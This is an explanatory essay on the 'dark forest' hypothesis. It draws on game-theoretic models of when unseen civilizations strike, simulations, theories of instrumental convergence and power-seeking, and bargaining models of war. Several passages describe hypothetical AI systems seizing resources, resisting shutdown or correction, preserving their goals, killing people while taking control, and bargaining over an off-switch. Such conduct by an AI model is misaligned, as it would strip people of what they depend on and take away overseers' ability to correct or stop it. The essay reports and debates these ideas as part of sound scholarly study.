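Korhonen and Yu expect unseen agents to punish an attacker, but those agents could just as well help it. In a September 2026 preprint, Dam asks what an agent can conclude if it assumes nothing about unseen agents. The agent wants to survive as long as possible. It has located a second agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. An unseen agent "acts" if it attacks the first agent, helps the first agent or strikes the second.

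In Dam's main example, the located agent is certain to keep attacking. The first agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a period in which nobody attacks it. Attacks on it succeed 99 percent of the time, and its own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time. If no unseen agent acts, the first agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the first three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of about 0.72 periods from striking.

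But suppose that unseen agents were going to destroy the aggressor anyway. Suppose also that they will attack the first agent if it strikes, and help it if it doesn't. Striking could then leave it worse off by almost 0.9 periods. Dam shows that striking remains the better choice under every belief about unseen agents only if the probability that one of them acts is at most

m/(m + a(n − 1)).

Here m is the advantage of striking when no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of getting through a period without an attack, and n is the number of periods after the first. With n = 2, the threshold is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445. It falls to 0.398 with n = 6 and to 0.039 with n = 200. The threshold falls because a helper could keep the agent alive almost indefinitely, while a successful strike removes only one danger.

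The same formula applies to the other courses of action, and the threshold is below one half for all of them. So an argument for striking, collaborating or doing neither fails if it assumes nothing about unseen agents and there is at least an even chance that an unseen agent acts, unless the agent making the choice knows that every alternative would be fatal.

The result shows only that, above the threshold, some belief about unseen agents makes another course better than striking. That belief may be far-fetched, and striking may still be best. In the example, the unseen agents have to respond almost perfectly to whatever the first agent does. If they never help, the threshold over two hundred periods rises from 0.039 to 0.474. Distance can also raise the threshold. If no reply can arrive before the fifth later period, the threshold over six periods rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

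Dam also shows that discovery can sometimes protect an agent. In another example, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it immediately. A strong enemy that was about to attack then thinks its target may already be dead and uses its only attack elsewhere. The striker expects to be alive at the start of 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it had neither struck nor revealed itself. This doesn't show that striking is wise in general, and Dam doesn't recommend any course of action.

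The possibility of help also weakens the case for consuming less to avoid being seen. Ou's condition for hiding assumes that detection makes extinction more likely, but a visible civilization might be safer if unseen agents were more likely to protect it than to attack it.

### Simulated forests

Ou ran two simulations to see which behaviour spreads when civilizations can find one another without being found themselves. He ran each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps.

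In the selection simulation, one hundred civilizations occupy fixed places on a map whose opposite edges join. Each inherits two traits, whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it finds. The speed of light limits both detection and strikes. A failed strike brings a counterattack, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a copy of a survivor takes its place, with a 2 percent chance of mutation. Survivors that have had more peaceful contacts are more likely to be copied.

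When 10 percent of civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 percent of the time, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in every run. Striking among peaceful civilizations also fell to 2 percent or less, although at those values striking is the safer action for two strangers under Ou's theorem. The theorem assumes that both sides have found each other, which rarely happened in the simulation. Most victims had never noticed their attacker, so killing them did little to make the attacker safer and exposed it to retaliation. Striking lasted only when 30 percent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 percent of the time and no other civilization could see the strikes.

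In the reasoning simulation, civilizations arise at different times, grow by using resources they share with their neighbours, and use Ou's formulas to decide whether to hide and whether to strike. Larger civilizations are easier to find but better at attacking. All start out believing that almost nobody strikes, and they revise this belief as they watch what happens to others. Most of those that survived for 100 steps learned to hide, and a median of 10 percent were broadcasting.

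Peaceful civilizations decided whether to strike mainly by comparing sizes. They struck 68 percent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, and 60 percent of those two to five times smaller. They struck only 1 percent of their peers and never struck anyone larger. A peer might survive and shoot back, which a much weaker civilization could almost never do. The table shows how the overall rate changed with the settings.

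| Setting | Share of discovered civilizations that peaceful ones struck (median) |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in technology | 18% |
| Strikes easier for others to see | 14% |
| Beliefs never updated | 14% |
| Strikes cost a hundred times more | 1% |

Witnesses did restrain the strong, though a high penalty for striking restrained them far more. Removing every hostile civilization made almost no difference, since the peaceful ones still killed the weak. Only 13 percent of newcomers lived for 100 steps, and about 20 civilizations were alive at a time. When Ou made all civilizations equal and stopped them from growing, none of the peaceful ones struck first, 87 percent of newcomers survived, and about 160 were alive at a time. Some of that difference comes from growth itself, since new civilizations could arise only on unclaimed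 territory.

Neither simulation shows whether fear would reduce consumption. Civilizations don't grow in the selection simulation, and in the reasoning simulation they grow automatically and can't choose to stay small. But since peaceful civilizations never struck anyone larger than themselves, size gave some protection, which is a reason to grow. Ou chose the settings himself and presents the results as illustrations, not as evidence about the universe.

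Kwan Hong Tan's *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* (2026), another preprint, describes a simulation in which civilizations enter and leave a galaxy. According to Dam, attackers consider only whether their target will retaliate, but an attack also makes nearby observers more hostile. Witnesses in Tan's model can therefore spread conflict without deterring it. Tan concludes that a dark forest emerges only under some conditions.

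### Who would do the killing?

Smith objects that if all civilizations hide and avoid building anything large, nobody is left to exterminate any that don't. He finds it plausible that civilizations would hide from a possible killer, but not that every civilization would have to become one.

Ou's simulations partly answer the objection. In the selection simulation, most civilizations kept broadcasting when none were hostile and contact was valuable enough, so widespread silence does depend on some civilizations being hostile. But a hostile minority of 10 percent was enough to silence nearly all the others. In the reasoning simulation, most established civilizations hid but still attacked weaker ones.

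The objection is stronger against the claim that fear would keep consumption low. Interstellar weapons may need so much energy that a civilization couldn't build one if it stayed small to avoid notice. If fear kept every civilization small, there would soon be little to fear, and it would be safe to grow again. Unless such weapons need little energy, fear can keep most civilizations small only if a few have already taken enough resources to be dangerous.

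## Does almost every goal call for more resources?

Civilizations might keep growing because resources help with almost anything an agent might want. This explains their growth better than the novel's axioms or fear of rivals, which are only partial explanations. If it is right, even an agent with a harmless goal and no rivals might keep taking more and more resources.

### Why resources help with so many goals

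A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as resources and survival.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every goal calls for more resources in a 2008 paper on what he called the basic drives of AI. He outlines the steps on his website, in Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007). A system with goals will try to improve itself, and to do that well it will turn its goals into a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the system values it. It will then try to protect that function from change and itself from harm, to acquire resources, and to use them efficiently. In a talk on the paper, which he posted as Self-Aware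 Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on this design.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012 and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that some means would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More matter and energy would let it run more computers, so Bostrom thinks the AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might threaten it.

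This argument depends little on competition. Bostrom expects even a superintelligence without rivals to keep accumulating resources, because it could always use them to build backups, defences or more of whatever it values. Self-copying probes would also let it reach distant resources while using few of its own.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and an AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take over. These cases are unusual, so they don't refute a thesis about most goals. A more serious difficulty is that the thesis treats three questions as one: whether resources are useful, whether they are worth what an agent must give up to get them, and whether the agent will ever stop wanting more. Resources can be useful to an agent that would never give up much to get them, or that would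 stop once it had enough.

### A model of an agent that strips what it does not value

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put Omohundro's argument in mathematical form. Their model has a single agent and a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions may use up resources, return them or produce more. Resources can be energy, matter or technologies that make new actions possible.

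The agent gives each region's final state a value, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when it will take resources from such a region anyway.

Their answer relies on what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that gives back everything the agent put in and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. The paper proves three theorems about cheap lunches:

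- If a cheap lunch uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves spare, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region it is indifferent to.
- If the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from that region.
- This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

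Suppose the agent can reach a total of 100 without touching Earth and 103 with Earth's resources. If the difference between the best and worst state of Earth is worth 2 to the agent, it takes the resources. If the difference is worth 5, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do.

The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit. Having extra resources never hurts the agent in this model, so it has no reason to refuse them unless taking them damages something it values.

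They illustrate the result with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region with four 0s and is indifferent to another region with four bits. Using only the first region, it would have to burn two bits to flip the other two, leaving it with two 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it can flip all four bits in the first. When the agent has enough 0s left to flip elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the region it doesn't value, or all but one.

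An agent that does value the region also changes it, setting many of the bits to 1 and burning the rest. Anyone who lived there and liked the bits as they were would be disappointed whether or not the agent valued the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Their general theorems prove only that every best plan takes something from the region, not that it takes everything. In the Bit Universe, the agent takes everything because the model assumes it has plenty of 0s that it still wants to flip. If only one 0 remained elsewhere, the agent would need to burn only one bit and would have no use for the others.

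The model also has no rivals, so it leaves out most of what makes the dark forest frightening. Other agents appear only as part of a region whose behaviour the agent can predict. Some critics of Omohundro had argued that intelligent agents would also find trade and cooperation useful. The model's agent does trade with a region's inhabitants, but only while trade brings in more than force would. Whether it becomes a resource hog therefore depends on how much stronger it is than they are.

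### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) added a second agent in a series of experiments. These used a small maze with 31 open cells, where one simulated agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Each agent's goals were random rewards for being in particular cells, and the two sets of rewards were unrelated. The human agent learned first. The AI agent then learned its best response while the human agent's behaviour stayed fixed, on the assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do.

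For every pair of positions, they calculated each agent's power, meaning the average future reward it could expect across many possible goals. They then correlated the two agents' power to check whether positions that were good for one were bad for the other. A correlation of −1 would mean one agent's power fell in a perfect straight-line relationship as the other's rose, and 0 would mean there was no linear relationship.

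| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted agents (δ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted agents (δ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The agents' power was opposed in every case, even though their goals were unrelated. The human agent had less power when the AI agent stood at a junction, where the AI had more places to go. Forbidding the agents to share a cell made their interests less opposed if they were short-sighted, because both did worse when they stood next to each other and blocked each other's way. Far-sighted agents' interests became more opposed, because the AI agent gained from positions that let it trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

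The correlations don't measure how much power was at stake, which could be small. In one comparison, a short-sighted human agent's power was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction. The agents couldn't stockpile anything or use anything up, and the reported results concern the value of positions, not how often the AI agent trapped the human one. So the experiments support the idea that unrelated goals can bring agents into conflict over a shared space, but they don't test whether an agent would take all it could.

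An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. He adds that power is probably at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

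### When useful resources are not worth taking

Gallow accepts that resources would probably be useful to an agent, but he denies that the agent will therefore try to get them. A billion dollars would help him with his own goals, yet he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He also imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

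One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that it would hardly notice the downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about its desires. That is true of some downsides, but time and energy are useful for most goals too, and an agent that gets better at gathering resources will use less of both.

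Gallow tests the thesis without assuming anything about what an agent desires. He picks the agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds biases towards leaving less to luck, keeping one's present desires, and choosing acts that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent making a one-off decision has no later occasion to spend resources and so no reason to save them. When decisions follow one another, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping more choices open, and resources are often what makes later choices possible. He regards keeping choices open and acquiring resources as different things that may overlap in particular decisions. How often they overlap depends on the decisions that real agents face, which can't be settled by his mathematics.

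Tarsney uses a similar method but finds more support for the thesis. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less probable. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would take at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to giving an agent this advantage.

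But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of that disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody could predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

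The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to total control, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have no trade-offs to make. Tarsney thinks that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to pursue it. In a world of many strong agents, where none could hope for such power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. This is a problem for the wider version of the dark forest idea, because the argument for trying to take everything is strongest when there is hardly any competition left, and trying is risky when competitors are strong enough to resist.

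Even a weak agent can sometimes make itself not worth exploiting. Self-Aware Systems (2009) describes "Mutually Assured Distraction", in which each agent makes its own structure so complicated that rivals waste resources trying to understand it. Setting a hard problem is probably much easier than solving one, so a weaker agent might survive beside a stronger one. This defence would work only against rivals that had to understand the agent before they could exploit it.

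*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that arguments about AI often combine: that power may be useful to an agent, that the agent may pursue it, and that the agent may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that theorems about the usefulness of power don't show that an AI would lack such scruples.

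Thorstad makes this complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares in particular. An agent with no concern for people would unsurprisingly use their resources. If the agent has some concern, the weight it gives to the human region is an input to the Bit Universe. If designers set that weight high enough, the same theorems imply that the agent would move resources towards people. Thorstad calls this a simple matter, which is true of the toy model. For real AI systems, the main dispute is whether designers can reliably choose the goals, and the theorems don't support either side.

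The number of options open to an agent is also a poor guide to what it will do, unless we know how it values them. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping more options open, and so has reason to avoid being shut down. Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most agents will go there and spend forever doing something like counting sheep. But an agent that saw no important difference between the states would have no reason to go.

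Sharadin (2024) objects to an earlier step. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. An action might promote a goal by making success more probable, or by fitting the goal in some other way. He concludes that both accounts weaken the support for Bostrom's most alarming claims.

### Does the appetite ever end?

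How much an agent will risk for more resources depends on how much it values each additional unit. Suppose an agent is sure to get half of all resources if it keeps the peace. If it fights, it has a 60 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. An agent whose utility is proportional to its resources values peace at 0.5 and fighting at 0.6, so it fights. An agent whose utility is the square root of its resources values peace at about 0.71 (the square root of one half) and fighting still at 0.6, so it keeps the peace.

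The table shows how good the odds would have to be for four kinds of agent. Each agent values having everything at 1 and having nothing at 0.

| How the agent values resources | Value of a sure half | It fights if its chance of winning is |
|---|---|---|
| Only having everything counts | 0 | above zero |
| In proportion to the amount | 0.5 | above 50% |
| By the square root of the amount | 0.71 | above 71% |
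| Half is enough, and more adds nothing | 1 | never high enough |

Only the last of these agents can reach a point where it has enough. The square-root agent gains less from each extra unit, but it always gains something. Diminishing returns make such an agent cautious about gambling with what it has, but it would still take everything if it could do so safely. The example also assumes that the agent's half is secure, which requires a division that both sides can enforce.

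Even a modest goal can call for ever more resources. The milk-delivering superintelligence has little use for extra resources if it wants to be quick. But if it wants to be as certain as possible that the milk arrives, it can always add another spare carton or another guard on the road. Each one makes success slightly more probable, so there is no obvious point at which it should stop.

Designers might instead build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon. They doubt that this would be safe, because an agent that doesn't need to take everything could still choose a plan that does, such as building a second agent that is harder to satisfy.

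An agent with mixed goals can also keep having a use for more resources. It might have 99 goals that a small supply would satisfy and one that could absorb any amount. Once it had met the first 99, it would put everything else into the last. People often have mixtures like this and still stop acquiring more, because effort, boredom and other people get in the way. An agent without those limits would need some other reason to stop.

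Omohundro's argument implies that an agent that started with a satiable appetite would protect it from change, just as an insatiable agent would. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a modest agent could become greedy, or a greedy one modest, without being irrational. Even if insatiable agents were rare at first, they might spread faster than the others.

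### Abundance and the price of sharing

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people would lose little by sharing if resources were very abundant. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considered what powerful people and countries should want if advanced technology could multiply the world's resources many times. Each would gain far more from the growth than from raising its share of the result. Fighting over shares would risk the larger gain for the smaller one, so even selfish parties should prefer an arrangement that leaves everyone much better off.

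Whether an agent should fight for everything can depend on how much there is to divide. Suppose two rivals can either split all the resources equally or fight for all of them, with the loser left with 1 unit. Suppose also that each doubling of an agent's resources is worth the same to it, as with logarithmic utility. If there are 4 units in total, the agent should fight if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. If there are 2,000 units, it should fight only if its chance is above 91 percent.

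If utility is proportional to resources, abundance does much less to discourage fighting. The agent should fight if its chance of winning is above 33 percent when there are 4 units and above 50 percent when there are 2,000, and the threshold never goes higher, however large the total. Drexler's argument therefore works for agents with strongly diminishing returns, as most people have for their own consumption, but less well for an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible and values each further digit as much as the last.

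The argument also depends on the other side being able to fight back. In this example, even the agent with logarithmic utility attacks when its chance of winning is 99 percent. An agent with abundant resources loses little by sharing, whether the other side is a serious rival or helpless, but if it is selfish, it has a reason to share only with a rival who could win.

### Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

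Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and still collect almost all of the light. Some people find it hard to believe that such a powerful agent would kill everyone for so small a gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered an early form of this objection from Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that, however much is available elsewhere, an indifferent agent would spare Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and Earth is rich in energy. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million more on average.

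Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, made the same case in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 was of Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he has so much more, since he could still buy something else with it. An agent with an unlimited appetite would likewise have a use for Earth's sunlight, which carries thousands of times more energy than humanity uses.

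Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that ordinary trade would protect people. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. That result doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side won't take its land. Horses could still do useful work after the tractor was invented, but for many of them that work was worth less than their feed.

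The strength of Yudkowsky's comparison depends on Arnault's indifference to strangers, and few people are completely indifferent. Many rich people give away far more than one part in 2.2 billion of their wealth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in discussions with Soares in 2023 that an AI might care about people very slightly, perhaps because it had learned from them, and that this could be enough for it to spare them. The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also implies that very little concern is needed. If an agent values light in proportion to the amount, and all the Sun's light is worth 1 to it, their argument for taking Earth's share fails once the agent values Earth at more than about 0.00000000045.

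Soares doubts that a slight concern would take the right form. An AI might care a little about something that resembles human welfare, and then satisfy that concern with creatures it liked better or with stored copies of human brains. The Bit Universe somewhat supports this worry, since an agent there still rearranges a region it values. But Thorstad's objection applies here too. The agent can only count 1s, so it can't value leaving a region as its inhabitants want it, whereas a real AI might care about that.

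Sparing people might also require an AI to give up more than sunlight. A superintelligence built on Earth would probably want to start with the materials around it, and working around eight billion people could slow it down. It might also kill people while it was still taking control, because they could resist or build a rival. Christiano thought an AI was more likely to kill people for this reason than because it needed their atoms. It would be killing out of fear, as in the dark forest, and an AI that wanted few resources could have the same motive.

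In 2024 David Matolcsi made a stranger proposal, which relies on trade with people who aren't present. He suggested that if humans ever control a superintelligence, they could simulate AIs that have seized power and reward the ones that spare their humans. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might leave Earth alone in case it was, since it would give up so little. Soares had objected to earlier ideas of this kind, arguing that people who have lost control have nothing to offer, so someone else has to provide the resources to save them. In Matolcsi's proposal, the humans who control a superintelligence would provide those resources, but this works only if the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation and expects the humans to keep their promise.

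## Can rivals divide resources instead of fighting over them?

Fighting is a wasteful way to get more resources, because weapons use them up and battles ruin part of what the winner hoped to gain. Two rivals who foresee this have a reason to agree on a division instead. The dark forest idea implies that they will fail to agree because they can't trust each other. Political scientists who study war have found that mistrust includes several different obstacles to agreement, some easier to remove than others.

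### Why some division beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states ever fight, since war brings losses to both sides. He starts from a simple calculation that political scientists call the bargaining model of war.

Suppose A and B both want something that is worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the war, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These add up to 0.8 because the war destroys 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

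In general, if A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of a on A and b on B, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b. Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of winning, so they are also large when there is little to win. Two civilizations with plenty of empty star systems nearby should therefore easily find a border that both prefer to war.

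But a peaceful division can be very unequal. If A would win with probability 0.95, fighting is worth −0.05 to B, so B would do better to hand over everything than to fight. Rivals in this model have a reason to avoid war, but a strong agent has no reason to take less than it could win by force.

### Rivals who disagree about their chances

If the two sides expect different results from a war, there may be no division that both prefer to fighting. Suppose each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the resource's value. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.6, it won't accept a share below 0.5. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.3, it won't let A have more than 0.4. They can agree only if A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate by no more than their combined losses, which are 0.2 here.

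If two rivals both expect to win a fight, at least one of them must be wrong, so they would both gain from comparing what they know. But each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. A side that proves its strength can also lose the advantage it reveals. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan's spies had clearly identified Russian weaknesses in northeast Asia, but Russian leaders refused to compromise because they believed that Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

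Luo Ji's chain of suspicion is about motives, but rivals who know each other's motives can still be unsure of each other's strength. That uncertainty should shrink once fighting starts, because battles show who is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore doubts that it explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually had a good idea of each other's abilities.

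### Goods that cannot be split

Some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he thinks it rarely does so by itself. The side that gets the prize can compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue. The two sides could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

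Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are never a separate cause of war, because war is itself a lottery, and one that harms both sides. If A and B drew lots for the throne with the same 60 percent chance for A, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from a war. An agent that values only having everything would refuse to share, but for the same reason it should still prefer drawing lots to fighting a destructive war with the same odds.

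The difficulty is that the loser still has its army after the draw, and going to war is still worth more to it than accepting nothing. An agent that wanted everything would have no reason to honour the result unless something made it.

### Deals that one side will later break

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. It can arise even when both sides judge each other's strength correctly and have no doubt about each other's motives.

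Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They could promise to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the promises, neither has much reason to trust the other. This resembles the dark forest, except that the gunslingers can talk and each knows exactly what the other wants.

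Peace is possible only if A's chance of winning when it attacks first exceeds its chance when B does by less than the total cost of the war. Suppose again that war costs each side 0.1, or 0.2 in total. If A wins with probability 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.55 when B does, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 keeps the peace. If those chances are 0.75 and 0.45, A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.55, so no deal is possible. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone explain many real wars. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

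He thinks shifts in power cause trouble more often. Suppose A and B divide resources worth 1 in every round. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from the next round onwards that probability will be 0.9. A war permanently decides who gets the resources, and it leaves each side worse off by 0.1 in every round from then on, as might happen if the fighting permanently ruined some of the land.

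If B fights now, it can expect 0.3 in every round. If it waits, the most that A can give it today is everything. But from the next round A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and at most 0.2 is left for B. With a discount factor of δ, B prefers to fight now when

0.3/(1 − δ) > 1 + 0.2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 0.3 > 1 − 0.8δ, or δ > 0.875. This follows from Powell's general condition, which compares how fast power shifts with how much the two sides would save by not fighting.

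| What B can expect if it waits | Today | Each later round | B fights now if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance rises to 0.9 and A is as generous as it can credibly be | 1 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| A's chance rises to 0.9 and A presses its full advantage | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A's chance rises to only 0.75 and A is as generous as it can credibly be | 1 | 0.35 | never |

A patient B is more likely to fight, because it cares more about the rounds when it will be weak. Fearon points out that B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack.

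Liu's technological explosion is a power shift of this kind. In the novel, it is dangerous because nobody can tell what a newly powerful civilization will want. The bargaining model suggests it would be dangerous even between civilizations that understood each other perfectly, because the weaker one cannot promise to keep accepting today's terms once it is stronger.

A slower rise makes a deal easier. If A's chance took ten rounds to reach 0.9, A could let B have everything in the meantime, and B would prefer to fight only if δ were above about 0.987. A could also give up some of what was making it stronger. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were sometimes expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack preventively.

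Dividing resources peacefully is harder because they are often a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A concession that would satisfy a rival now can make it strong enough to demand the rest later, so even an agent that wants little may refuse to give anything up. Fearon describes unpublished work in which he finds that such a war can break out only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of winning. If the two sides can trade land in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the deal.

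### When patience keeps the peace

Patience has the opposite effect when neither side can eliminate the other. In the repeated grabbing game, the threat of permanent retaliation deters both agents from grabbing if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5.

Ou turns this into a limit on delay. Let g, w and p now stand for the payoffs of 5 for grabbing from a restrained rival, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual grabbing. Let r be the rate at which agents discount the future, and let τ be the time before the victim's response arrives. Restraint holds if

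rτ ≤ ln((g − p)/(g − w)).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the threat still works if the response takes up to 69 years. News of the betrayal has to reach the victim and the response has to come back, so the rivals can be about 35 light-years apart. The limit on response time is about 690 years at a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, and about seven years at 10 percent.

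Delay is hardly an obstacle for rivals on the same planet. Two companies, states or AI systems can usually retaliate soon enough that the thief still cares about the punishment. It matters more whether the victim can retaliate at all. Fearon notes that no amount of repetition helps the gunslingers, since a dead rival cannot retaliate. The threat of retaliation also weakens if the grab makes the thief so strong that the victim's response no longer hurts.

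Whether patience favours peace therefore depends on what an agent can gain from a single success. A patient agent holds back if betrayal brings a brief gain and a long punishment, but it has more reason to fight while it can if one victory settles the division of resources for good.

### Could humans and AI systems reach a bargain?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. He leaves aside much stronger systems, which might lose almost nothing in a conflict with humanity.

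Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to turn an AI system's test scores into a chance of victory, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Some human weapons, including biological ones, might have no effect on machines. AI systems may also weigh evidence differently from people. Some humans may refuse to believe that an AI could resist them at all, in which case they would see no need to bargain.

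He also worries about shifts in power. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers train them on more data with more computing power, and they may increasingly help to improve themselves. People might then want to act while they still could. Some of the most natural compromises would also shift power, so neither side could treat them as minor concessions. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

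The argument about shifts in power is weaker than it appears, because the trends Goldstein cites measure how well AI systems predict text and perform on tests. If test scores are a poor guide to the chance of victory, rising scores are also a poor guide to how fast that chance is changing. But people might attack merely because they believe a shift is coming, so uncertainty about its size is not very reassuring.

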